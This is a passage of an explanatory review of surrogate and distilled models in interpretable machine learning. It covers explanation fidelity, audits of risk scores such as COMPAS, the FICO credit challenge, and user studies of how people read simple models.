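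A surrogate is meant to describe the network, including its mistakes, so none of this makes it unfaithful. But this still matters to readers who use the surrogate to learn about insurance costs or house prices, or who take high fidelity as evidence that the network can be trusted.

### Equal answers and equal reasons

If the bank's network decides by postcode and its tree by income, the tree can match the network and still give false reasons. Invented records of 1,000 applicants show how often this could happen:

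| | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| Poor postcode | 480 | 20 |
| Wealthy postcode | 20 | 480 |

If the network refuses everyone from a poor postcode and the tree refuses everyone with a low income, they agree on 960 of the 1,000 applicants, a fidelity of 96%. The tree correctly predicts 480 of the network's 500 refusals, but low income is not why the network refused those people. If one of them found a better-paid job and applied again from the same address, the network would still refuse her.

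If the 40 exceptions weren't in the records, the tree's fidelity would be 100%, but its reasons would still be false. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) uses two perfectly correlated features in this way to prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead people about which features a model uses. The tree would disagree with its teacher only when the correlation broke down. For example, if the bank opened a branch in a city where all four groups were equally common, the tree's fidelity there would be 50%.

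A tree learner with access to both features would choose postcode in this example, because postcode matches the network in all 1,000 cases. It could choose income instead if the two features were perfectly correlated or if the student's data lacked postcode. Real data often contain many correlated features, and Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, list highly correlated inputs among the difficulties explanation methods face in engineering.

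One way to compare the reasons themselves is to look at how each model responds to small changes in its inputs. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, use this idea to define an "explanation gap":

$$\mathcal{G}(f,\tilde{f}) = \int_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde{f}(x) \rVert_2^2 \, dx$$

The model is $f$, and $\tilde{f}$ is the simpler function that the explanation implicitly describes. The gradient, $\nabla$, lists how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. Suppose a network's score equals the first of two features, a surrogate's score equals the second, and the two features are equal in every recorded case. The scores match in all of these cases, but the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each case adds 1² + 1², or 2, to the gap. The definition doesn't suit ordinary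 decision trees, because a tree's output is flat except at its thresholds, where it jumps.

Mehrpanah and colleagues studied image networks, where an explanation is often a map of the pixels that affect the output. A map of the raw gradient looks grainy, so methods such as SmoothGrad average the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the image to produce a smoother map. That map is the correct gradient of a smoother function, but not of the network. Since nobody normally writes the smoother function down, they couldn't directly measure the gap between it and the network. Instead, they measured how much each method changed the map's "expected frequency", which is higher for grainier maps.

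On two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the widely used GradCAM method had the largest gap. For one network, its gap was 0.130 in the paper's units, and the next largest was 0.031. In a test on a smaller network, SmoothGrad reduced the expected frequency from 0.390 to 0.286, a gap of 0.104. The researchers then trained the same kind of network with units that respond gradually instead of switching on abruptly. Its raw gradient had an expected frequency of 0.202, and the gap was zero because the raw gradient involves no surrogate. For this network, simplifying the model produced a smoother explanation than simplifying the map did, with no loss of faithfulness.

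However, a small gap on this measure doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful, because two equally grainy maps have the same expected frequency even if they highlight different pixels.

### Explanations that misled law students

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether high-fidelity explanations could mislead people. They recruited 47 law students who knew something about bail decisions. The students chose which of 37 features of defendants a model should use, and which it should leave out, when predicting whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. They most wanted to leave out race and gender, and to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

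The researchers then prepared a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. It was a readable set of rules, so the researchers could show it to some participants and see whether people who knew how it worked would trust it. In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either these rules or one of three explanations of them. The instructions warned that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Each student then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

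| What the students saw | Includes race and gender | Includes the features they wanted | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The three explanations differed by less than two percentage points in fidelity, but trust ranged from 10% to 88%. Participants mostly based their answers, by their own account, on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. The model did use race, though participants were sensible to prefer one that ignored it. The first and third explanations could leave race out and still match the model because other features carry much of the same information.

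Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages are uncertain, though the differences are large. Lakkaraju and Bastani also designed the model and the explanations to produce this result. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a company could hide discrimination behind a high-fidelity surrogate, but it doesn't show how often surrogates mislead people by accident.

In a second test, the six remaining students could explore different explanations of the same model and ask, for instance, how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result supports letting regulators, rather than the company, choose which features a surrogate must include.

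### Students that reveal how a score works

The best evidence that a student can correctly explain its teacher comes from *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017). They audited risk scores from models they could not query, using only records that contained the scores, the true outcomes and some of the features.

They train a student on these records to predict the score, and an outcome model to predict what actually happened. Both are additive models, which have a separate curve for each feature showing how much each value adds to the prediction. An auditor can subtract one model's curve for a feature from the other's. If the student's curve for age is higher at 60 than the outcome model's, for example, the score seems to rate people of 60 as riskier than the records justify. Because both models are of the same kind and use the same data, the difference is less likely to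 come from the method.

Tan and colleagues give the student features such as race and gender, even when the score isn't supposed to use them. If they left race out, any racial bias would spread across correlated features such as income and education, where an auditor would struggle to see it. Lakkaraju and Bastani exploited this in their third explanation.

They checked the method on two scores whose inputs they knew. The first was a simple formula for predicting whether someone stopped by the New York police had a weapon. It gave three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in the clothing. Trained on 126,457 records with 40 features, the student recovered these weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero.

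The second test used a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The published data had 16 features, and the police said the score used only eight. The student relied on those eight and gave no importance to the others, which included race and sex. Some of the unused features helped the outcome model predict shootings, so the student had learned which features the score used, not just the ones that were useful. This is stronger evidence than the New York test gave, because the New York score was a simple sum that the student could copy exactly.

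The method worked less well on COMPAS. The student and the outcome model showed similar effects for previous offences, but the student gave black defendants a higher risk, and white defendants a lower one, than the outcomes justified. The student could represent nonlinear effects, so this result is less open to Rudin's objection that ProPublica's linear model couldn't represent the effect of age properly.

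However, the student's typical error was about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. A random forest did no better, so the error didn't come from the student's simplicity. Adding about 3,000 people to the data reduced the error only from 2.00 to 1.98. Tan and colleagues suspected that the records lacked features that COMPAS uses. To test this, they checked whether the student and the outcome model tended to make large errors on the same people, as they should if a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome. The correlation between the two models' errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other scores.

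The apparent effect of race might therefore come from a missing feature that is correlated with race. Tan and colleagues point out that the outcomes may also reflect discrimination, so a score that agrees with the outcomes isn't necessarily fair. Auditors can still use their method to check whether the records are too incomplete for the student's reasons to be reliable, which a fidelity figure alone can't show.

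### Local surrogates and known failures

If no simple student is faithful everywhere, an engineer can build one for a single decision. LIME, the best-known method of this kind, makes many slightly altered copies of a case and runs the teacher on each. It then fits a simple student, usually a linear model, to the teacher's outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original.

LIME can separate the effects of features that go together in the records, because it tests the network on altered copies of an applicant. For example, the network might refuse an applicant with a low income and a poor postcode. If it would also refuse copies of her with a higher income but approve copies with a wealthy postcode, LIME would correctly give postcode a large weight and income almost none.

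But Yao and colleagues warn that such methods are most reliable when the copies resemble real data and the model is nearly linear in the region they cover. The first condition causes a problem when features are correlated. If the copies keep income and postcode together, they look realistic but can't show which of the two matters. Separating the two can show this, but the resulting copies may be unlike anything in the network's training data, and its outputs for them may be erratic. A stronger correlation makes it harder to avoid both problems.

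A straight line may also fit badly even close to the original case. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) used lines that can bend and sampled its copies directly from the region of interest. This reduced the difference from the model's output by 32% on average compared with other local methods.

A local explanation can be right for the person who receives it but wrong for other people. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) used LIME's explanations to predict the model's answers for new cases in three credit datasets. The false positive rates, which reflect how often an explanation implied a positive answer that the model didn't give, were 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33%. An applicant may therefore be approved for a stated reason while her neighbour is rejected, even though the same reason applies to him.

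Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, took this idea further by trying to rebuild a model's predictions from its explanations alone. They added up the effects that an explanation gave for each feature and compared the total with the model's output on new data. SHAP, which divides each prediction into contributions from the individual features, did best across 13 real data sets, where features were usually correlated. On artificial data with independent features, it did slightly worse than simple curves of the model's average prediction. This test is harder to pass than a comparison of a few examples, but it still compares only outputs. If income and postcode nearly always went together, an explanation based on income would do well even if the model used postcode.

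Reporting where a surrogate fails is another partial remedy. Yao and colleagues recommend stating the share of cases in which a local surrogate fits acceptably, and marking the regions where a global one is unreliable. The bank's income tree shows that the choice of regions matters. Its fidelity is 96% for both low and high incomes, and for each kind of postcode. Only a report that combines the two features would show that the tree is wrong about all 40 people whose income isn't typical for their postcode. An auditor who looked at those 40 decisions would quickly see that the network follows postcode.

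People who can query the teacher can also search for its faults directly. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, planted one flaw in each of 24 copies of models that predict outcomes after a stroke. In some copies, they reversed the effect of a known risk factor. A language model that could only query the copies found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts, and a program written for the task found all 24. The language model also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described effects that were real but small, while 15% of all checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model.

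The language model's surrogates typically had 128 terms, compared with 42 in an analyst's, but accounted for less than two percentage points more of the variation in the clinical models' scores. A doctor would struggle to read either version, and could probably do without most of the detail that the longer one adds.

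## How much performance a simple model costs

If the bank replaces its network with a tree, simplicity may cost it accuracy, which means more bad loans and more good customers refused. If the tree is only a surrogate, the bank's decisions stay as accurate as before, and the cost is in fidelity instead. Craven and Shavlik's results for TREPAN show how different the two costs can be, here in percentage points:

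| | Heart | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost if the tree replaces the network | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Fidelity lost if the tree explains the network | 5.9 | 14.3 | 7.6 | 4.1 |

The tree can't lose more accuracy than fidelity, because only cases where the two models disagree can make their accuracies differ. It usually loses less, because it is right in some of those cases. Reporting only the lost accuracy can therefore make a poor surrogate look good.

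### How much of the gap distillation closes

To see how much distillation helps a replacement, we can compare the distilled tree with its teacher and with a plain tree that learned only from the true answers. The share of the gap in accuracy that distillation closes is

$$\frac{\text{distilled tree} - \text{plain tree}}{\text{teacher} - \text{plain tree}}$$

On heart disease, the network was 13.5 percentage points more accurate than C4.5's tree. TREPAN's tree was 10.8 points more accurate than C4.5's, so distillation closed 80% of the gap. The table shows the same calculation for TREPAN's other problems, Frosst and Hinton's soft trees, and the ordinary ten-level trees that Liu and colleagues distilled.

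| Student and problem | Plain tree | Distilled tree | Teacher | Share of gap closed | Points still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN, heart disease | 71.0% | 81.8% | 84.5% | 80% | 2.7 |
| TREPAN, promoters | 84.4% | 87.6% | 90.6% | 52% | 3.0 |
| TREPAN, protein coding | 90.3% | 91.4% | 94.1% | 29% | 2.7 |
| TREPAN, voting | 89.2% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 53% | 1.4 |
| Soft tree, MNIST digits | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% | 49% | 2.5 |
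| Soft tree, Letter | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% | 17% | 14.9 |
| Ordinary tree, MNIST digits | 84.50% | 86.55% | 99.25% | 14% | 12.7 |
| Ordinary tree, Connect4 | 70.44% | 73.42% | 86.62% | 18% | 13.2 |

Distillation helped every time, but it never closed the gap completely, and in the last three rows the student remained far behind its teacher.

The shares for TREPAN are rough, because the heart-disease gap is about 41 of 303 patients and the promoter gap is 29 of 468 DNA sequences, so a few cases would change the shares noticeably. The shares also count the benefit of TREPAN's m-of-n questions, which C4.5 can't use, as if it came from the teacher. If ID2-of-3, which can use them, replaces C4.5 as the plain tree, the share falls to a little over 70% for heart disease and about 16% for protein coding.

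### Why part of the gap remains

In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) worked out when restricting the choice to simple models reduces accuracy. They leave interpretability undefined and suppose that someone has marked some models in a large family $\mathcal{H}$ as interpretable. They call the smaller family $\mathcal{H}_I$. For example, if $\mathcal{H}$ contains all decision trees, $\mathcal{H}_I$ might contain those with at most 15 questions.

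A trained model's error rate on new cases then has two parts. The approximation error, $R^*$, is the error rate of the best model in the family, which no learner can beat. The estimation error, $E$, is the extra error that arises because limited training data lead the learner to pick a worse model than the best one. The cost of insisting on an interpretable model is

$$\big[R^*(\mathcal{H}_I) - R^*(\mathcal{H})\big] - \big[E(\mathcal{H}) - E(\mathcal{H}_I)\big]$$

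The first bracket is never negative, because every interpretable model also belongs to the larger family. The second is often positive, because a larger family contains more models that fit the training data by luck. Suppose the best complex model is wrong in 8% of cases and the best small tree in 10%, and invent some estimation errors:

| Training cases | Error of the complex model | Error of the small tree |
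|---|---|---|
| 300 | 8% + 6% = 14% | 10% + 1% = 11% |
| 100,000 | 8% + 0.2% = 8.2% | 10% + 0.1% = 10.1% |

The restriction improves accuracy by three points with 300 cases but lowers it by almost two with 100,000. Estimation error shrinks towards zero as the data grow, provided the family has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that its models can label in every possible way. The loss of accuracy therefore approaches the first bracket. If no interpretable model is as good as the best complex one, the restriction must reduce accuracy once there are enough data, and collecting more won't remove the loss.

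A shortage of data doesn't always favour the simple family either. With $m$ training cases and a family of capacity $C$ (a measure of its flexibility), estimation error normally shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{C/m}$. If the family contains a nearly perfect model, the error can shrink in proportion to $C/m$, which is much faster. With 10,000 cases and ignoring constants, the estimation error would be about 0.01 for a complex family of capacity 100 that contains such a model, and about 0.05 for a simple family of capacity 25 that doesn't.

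The result assumes yes-or-no answers, training cases drawn independently from the same population as future cases, and a learner that finds the model with the fewest training errors. Greedy tree learners and neural networks don't generally find that model. The judgement about which models are interpretable must also be independent of the training data. If the bank trains several trees and then asks its staff which ones make sense, the analysis no longer applies.

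A distilled tree comes from the same family as a plain tree, so it has the same approximation error. A teacher can help the learner find a better tree, but it can't improve on the best tree in the family. This limit probably explains most of the performance the soft tree lost on Letter. A soft tree of depth 8 has 256 leaves, each with one fixed answer, which allows about 26 leaves for each of ten digits but only about ten for each of 26 letters.

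Some of the loss may instead come from poor search. Suppose the right rule for the bank is "approve if A and B hold, or C and D, or E and F". Dziugaite and colleagues cite a proof that no learner can reliably find rules of this form in a reasonable time, unless a mathematical conjecture that most experts doubt turns out to be true. But the same rule can be written as a list of eight conditions that must all hold, such as "A or C or E" and "A or C or F". Lists of this kind are easy to learn, even though 20 yes-or-no features give 64,000 possible conditions to choose from. The resulting list can be very hard to read, however. So a short rule may exist even when only its longer equivalent is practical to learn.

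This is a good argument for training a complex model first, but the engineer still has to turn it into a simple one. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) notes that learning a decision tree from queries is also hard, and TREPAN uses only queries. The paper's own algorithm avoids this difficulty by using the network's internal structure. It can distil the network into a tree in polynomial time, so the work doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The algorithm relies on the network's internal values reflecting the paths through a suitable tree, and it wouldn't help where no small tree comes close to the network.

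### The FICO challenge

In 2018 the US credit-scoring company FICO challenged researchers to build an explainable model of credit risk. It supplied about 10,000 anonymised applications from homeowners for credit secured on their homes, with 23 features for each. The task was to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years of opening the account. About half of the applicants did, so guessing would be right about half the time. FICO also wanted the predicted risk to move in a fixed direction with certain features. For example, a longer credit history could never count against an applicant.

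Rudin's group entered a readable model instead of a black box with an explanation. The model, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), divides the features into ten groups, such as late payments and the length of the credit history. In each group, it adds up points and converts the total into a probability of default. It then weights the ten probabilities, adds them up and converts the sum into the final risk.

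One group contains only the "external risk estimate", which summarizes other risk markers and is better when higher. Every applicant with a recorded value starts at −1.094 points. The model adds 0.768 for a value below 81, another 0.595 below 76, another 0.748 below 71 and another 0.782 below 64. An applicant with a value of 60 gets all four additions, for a total of 1.799 points. Training doesn't allow negative additions, so a better value can never raise the predicted risk.

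The group published a fuller comparison in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021). They tested each standard algorithm twice, once on the original features and once on yes-or-no features such as "external risk estimate below 64":

| Model | Accuracy, original features | Accuracy, yes-or-no features |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin's group's model | – | 73.8% |
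| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Single decision tree | 70.2% | 71.2% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Neural network with two layers | 68.4% | 73.1% |
| Random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% |

XGBoost is a widely used program for building boosted trees, which are trained one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The readable model beat XGBoost by 0.6 points, but its accuracy typically varied by two points from one test sample to another. The results therefore show no measurable loss of accuracy from using a simple model on this task, but they don't show that the readable model is better. The entrants also ran the comparison themselves. Random forests usually beat single trees but did worse here, which suggests that better tuning might have helped some of the black boxes.

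Preparing the features mattered more than choosing the algorithm. Yes-or-no features raised the neural network's accuracy by 4.7 points, while the best and worst models in the last column differ by only 4.1 points. Copying a teacher model faithfully would have helped little, since even Vidal and colleagues' exact copies of random forests reached only 69.7% accuracy on FICO's credit data.

FICO gave the entry a recognition award. But Chen and colleagues doubted that they had served FICO as much as its customers, because a company may profit from keeping its model secret. A lender or scoring company could lose money by publishing a readable model, even if the model is just as accurate.

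### Students and houses

*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study by Johansson and colleagues of 16 classification tasks from pharmaceutical research. Random forests were the most accurate, but on average they beat the main transparent method by less than 5%.

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, measured both accuracy and how well people understood the models. They chose two public-policy tasks in which an official decides with the help of a prediction:

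- **Education:** predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students will fail their final year, so that a school can offer extra tutoring to at most 25% of them. The data have 33 features.
- **Housing:** predict which of 21,613 houses in King County, Washington, will sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors can inspect at most 25% of them. The data have 20 features.

They trained three kinds of black box and four kinds of interpretable model. Besides accuracy, they measured precision in the top quarter, which is the share of correct warnings among the 25% of cases with the highest scores. This measure matters more than accuracy to a school that can tutor only a quarter of its students. The "no model" row is a baseline that ignores the features.

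| Model | Education: accuracy | Education: precision | Housing: accuracy | Housing: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 89% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Random forest | 87% | 70% | 89% | 78% |
| Extra trees (a variant of the random forest) | 85% | 65% | 89% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 88% | 77% | 88% | 75% |
| Linear regression (two versions) | 87% | 70% | 87% | 74% |
| Decision tree | 82% | 58% | 86% | 78% |
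| No model | 77% | 20% | 75% | 20% |

The best interpretable model was within a point of the best black box in accuracy on both tasks. Their precision was equal on education, but XGBoost's was seven points higher on housing. In 1,000 inspections, XGBoost would find 850 houses above the threshold and the decision tree would find 780.

That seven-point advantage may be overstated. Bell and colleagues also report recall, the share of all expensive houses that appear in the top quarter. If every model flags the same number of houses, precision and recall must rise together. But XGBoost's recall was 77%, the same as the random forest's and only three points above the best interpretable model's.

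The accuracy a school would lose by using a simple model depends on which one it chooses. On education, the decision tree, which can be drawn as a diagram, was seven points less accurate than XGBoost. Logistic regression, which can be presented as a list of weights, was one point less accurate.

Bell and colleagues measured understanding in two studies, one on education with 168 people who worked in schools and one on housing with 168 people who worked in property. Each person used one black box and one interpretable model, in random order. The black box was a random forest, shown either alone or with SHAP explanations of how each feature affected the prediction. The interpretable model was either a decision tree shown with its diagram or a linear regression shown with its formula. Everyone also saw each feature's overall importance to the model.

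Participants predicted the model's output for a student or house and named the model's most important feature. They also rated how well they understood the system and how confusing it was. Neither study found a statistically significant difference between black boxes and interpretable models in how well participants did either task. For predicting the output, the p-value was 0.296 in both studies, so a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 30% of the time if the two kinds of model were equally easy to predict. For naming the most important feature, the p-values were 0.087 and 0.108.

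The type of display made a clearer difference. In the education study, 96% of people shown the random forest with SHAP named the first-year grade as the main feature, as did 94% with the linear formula, 87% with the random forest alone and 78% with the decision tree. Many people assumed that the feature at the top of the tree was the most important. In the housing study, 71 of the 84 people with the linear formula agreed on one feature, while those with the tree split between three features, chosen by 30, 24 and 20 people. The formula was less helpful for predicting a single output, perhaps because it describes the whole model rather than one case.

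Participants also found the interpretable models significantly more confusing in both studies. Bell and colleagues suggest that diagrams and formulas overloaded them with information. They conclude that accuracy and explainability don't trade off directly, and that interpretable models are not generally more explainable.

The conclusion about accuracy is well supported for these two tasks. The conclusion about understanding is weaker, because a non-significant result doesn't show that the models were equally easy to understand. The people who saw the random forest alone had the least to read, but they knew which features mattered most. A teacher who knows that first-year grades dominate can often guess who will fail without understanding anything else about the model. The second task also confused some participants, because it showed them one student or house but asked about the model as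 a whole.

Bell and colleagues add that a black box may be both the most accurate and the most explainable model, but they didn't test XGBoost, their most accurate model overall, with people. On the education data, the random forest they did test with people was no more accurate than linear regression.

Neither Bell and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested tabular foundation models, networks that learn from many tables in advance and then make predictions for a new one. If such a network beats boosted trees on a task, a simple model gives up more performance on that task than these figures suggest.

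### Why images cost more than tables

Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision, although she calls it a myth that accuracy must always fall as interpretability rises. The difference depends on how much of the feature construction is left to the model. In the credit data, someone has already turned years of bank records into features such as "percentage of accounts never overdue", so, as Chen and colleagues point out, the algorithm doesn't have to construct them. In an image of a handwritten digit, a single pixel contains almost no information about the digit. If a handwritten 3 moves two pixels to the left, many pixel values change even though the digit is the same. A network can learn to detect strokes and curves and combine them, whereas a tree that tests single pixels needs different tests for each position.

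Text poses a similar problem, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. "Not" reverses "good" in one review and "bad" in another, so a model that gives each word a fixed number of points will misclassify some sentences. A tree could test for pairs of words, but the number of possible pairs is enormous.

A simple model can be inaccurate even when the data fits naturally in a table. Letter's measurements and Connect4's board positions both do, but the distilled trees were still 13 to 15 points behind their teachers. A square on a Connect4 board, much like a pixel, matters only in combination with others. How much each feature reveals on its own is a better guide to the loss in accuracy, and people can sometimes design features that reveal more, as Rudin's group did.

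The economist Diane Coyle is less optimistic about simple models in public policy. In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, she argues that many important policy problems involve many interacting influences, and that black boxes tend to be most useful for such problems. She gives no measurements, and the education results suggest otherwise, but predicting exam failure from earlier grades may be easier than the problems she has in mind.

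### What a formal trade-off leaves open

Fazelpour (2024) argues in *Disciplining deliberation* that a trade-off between a model's accuracy and its interpretability doesn't necessarily force a choice between the goals those properties are meant to serve. For example, a hospital whose best readable model is two points less accurate than its best black box may not have to choose between accurate diagnosis and openness with patients. Fazelpour accepts that there is a formal trade-off whenever none of the most accurate models is interpretable. But a higher test score doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions, and a simpler model doesn't necessarily bring the benefits people expect from it.

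A model's performance score may measure the wrong outcome. Fazelpour cites a health-care system that used patients' medical spending as a measure of their need for care. Spending was an especially poor guide to the needs of Black patients. A model that predicted spending less accurately might have been better at finding people who were ill. Measures of simplicity can also measure the wrong thing. In one study he cites, people lost trust in predictions when they saw that a simple decision tree had produced them, although its simplicity was meant to win their trust.

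The most accurate model may also be the wrong partner for a human expert. In Fazelpour's example, two kinds of patient are equally common, and the figures are average losses, so lower is better:

| | First kind of patient | Second kind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Doctor | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Doctor with model A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.475 |
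| Doctor with model B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Model A is better on its own, but the doctor does better with model B, which does well on the cases she handles badly. This works only if someone sends each patient to either the doctor or model B, depending on which is better at that kind of case. The example doesn't assume that model B is readable, so it doesn't show that simple models are better partners. But a doctor who can read a model may find it easier to see which patients it handles badly, and that could be worth more than two points of accuracy.

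Fazelpour applies this to the philosopher Alex London's argument that in medicine, accuracy matters more than understanding how a model works. Even if London is right, a hospital that cares only about accurate decisions might do best with the less accurate, readable model. To find out, the hospital would have to measure how well its doctors decide with each model.

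## Whether simpler models help non-experts

Whether a simple model helps a bank's staff depends on what counts as help. A loan officer using the bank's three-question decision tree may be able to predict its answer, feel that she understands it, follow it when it is right, or overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers have measured all four outcomes, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, an officer who knows the tree by heart can predict every refusal and still fail to notice that a clerk has entered an applicant's savings as 5,000 instead of 50,000.

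### The apartment-price experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 laypeople and registered their hypotheses in advance. The participants, recruited through Amazon's website for small paid tasks, used a model to help them estimate the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and its distance from the subway.

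The researchers varied only how they presented the model. Some people saw a model that used two of the eight features, and others saw one that used all eight. In each case, half of them could see the coefficients (the model's weights) and half could not. The two-feature model was this sum:

```
350,000 dollars for each bathroom
plus 1,000 dollars for each square foot
minus 260,000 dollars
```

The eight-feature model kept these numbers and added weights for the other six features. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both models predicted the same price to the nearest $100,000, so any difference in people's behaviour on these apartments had to come from the presentation.

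In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned their true prices. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. A comparison group had no model. The table shows the averages for the ten ordinary apartments among the twelve, which can be compared with a typical price of about $1.2 million:

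| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of their own estimate from the model's | Error in their own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible coefficients | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Two features, hidden coefficients | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, visible coefficients | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight features, hidden coefficients | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
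| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

The visible two-feature model was the easiest to predict, as the researchers expected. It is simulatable in Lipton's sense, since anyone with a calculator could work out its predictions. For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, the sum is $1,015,000. The average error of $132,000 suggests that many people didn't do the arithmetic.

With eight features, people who saw all the coefficients were slightly worse at predicting the model than people who saw none and had only the practice examples to go on. In a later, unplanned analysis, the group that saw eight coefficients was significantly worse at this than the other three groups combined.

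People didn't follow the simple model more closely. In the planned comparison, their estimates were $155,000 from the model's price with the visible two-feature model and $151,000 with the hidden eight-feature model, a difference well within chance (p = 0.5). The models' average error on these apartments was about $180,000, so people could have reduced their error by $50,000 to $70,000 by copying the prediction.

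The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and divided the prices by ten, in case New York's prices had confused people from elsewhere. The results were nearly the same. People's guesses of the model's prediction were off by an average of $12,000 for the visible two-feature model and between $20,000 and $26,000 for the others.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people first estimated all twelve prices on their own, then saw the model and revised their estimates. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice, a standard measure of how far people move towards a recommendation:

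$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the first estimate, $u_2$ is the revised one and $m$ is the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and moves to $900,000 has a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.64 for the visible two-feature model and 0.60 for the hidden eight-feature model, a difference that was again not significant.

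However, the planned comparison changes two things at once. When we compare everyone who saw coefficients with everyone who didn't, those who saw them followed the model more in the third experiment (p = 0.001). The weight of advice was 0.64 in both groups that saw coefficients, and 0.55 and 0.60 in the groups that didn't. But in the first experiment, people who saw coefficients stayed about $12,000 further from the model's price than people who didn't (p = 0.016). Visible coefficients may therefore have a small influence on whether people follow a model, but its direction seems to depend on the procedure.

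### Why visible coefficients hid the model's mistakes

The last two apartments were unusual. One was a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms, and 750 square feet, which had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model valued it at $1.19 million and the eight-feature model at $1.10 million. People who had a model made worse estimates of its price than people who had none, and people who saw the coefficients did worst.

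The other was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models predicted a price of about $1.5 million, and $1,050,000 of that comes from the bathrooms in the two-feature sum. People who saw the coefficients stayed closer to this inflated price than people who didn't. The difference was modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation in the first experiment and a third in the second, but the researchers had expected the opposite effect.

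Their expectation was reasonable, because the coefficients reveal the fault. A reader who sees that every bathroom adds $350,000, however small the apartment, could guess that the model will overprice a small apartment with three bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the coefficients this way to design the apartment. The participants had the same information, but they were trying to price apartments rather than find flaws in the model.

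In the third experiment, visible coefficients did not cause this harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, people had already priced every apartment themselves, so they may have noticed the extra bathrooms before the model's details could distract them. Second, the screen showed them their own first estimate while they made their final one. In the first two experiments, it had shown their guess at the model's prediction. That prediction was far too high, and people who could see the two-feature sum guessed it accurately, so seeing their guess may have pulled their final estimate up.

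The fourth experiment separated these explanations. Its 800 participants didn't guess the model's prediction, so they had no such number to influence them. All of them used the two-feature model, and half saw a message that marked unusual apartments as possible outliers. The researchers also added an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The table shows people's average estimates:

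| Apartment and message | Model's prediction | Hidden coefficients | Visible coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet, no message | $1.5 million | $1.32 million | $1.43 million |
| 726 square feet, message | $1.5 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet, no message | $1.1 million | $0.92 million | $1.03 million |
| 350 square feet, message | $1.1 million | $0.84 million | $0.89 million |

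Without the message, visible coefficients again raised people's estimates by about $110,000 for each apartment. The number on the screen can't fully explain this increase, because the researchers had removed it. With the message, the difference disappeared for one apartment and was no longer significant for the other.

This fits the researchers' explanation that the coefficients overloaded people with information, so that they overlooked the strange layout. It doesn't prove it, because the experiments didn't record what people looked at or thought about. The message might also have worked by making people doubt the model. And it was only a partial remedy. People who saw it still valued the 726-square-foot apartment at $1.27 million, almost twice the price of the slightly larger real one with two bathrooms. (The invented apartment has no true price, so the size of their error is unknown.)

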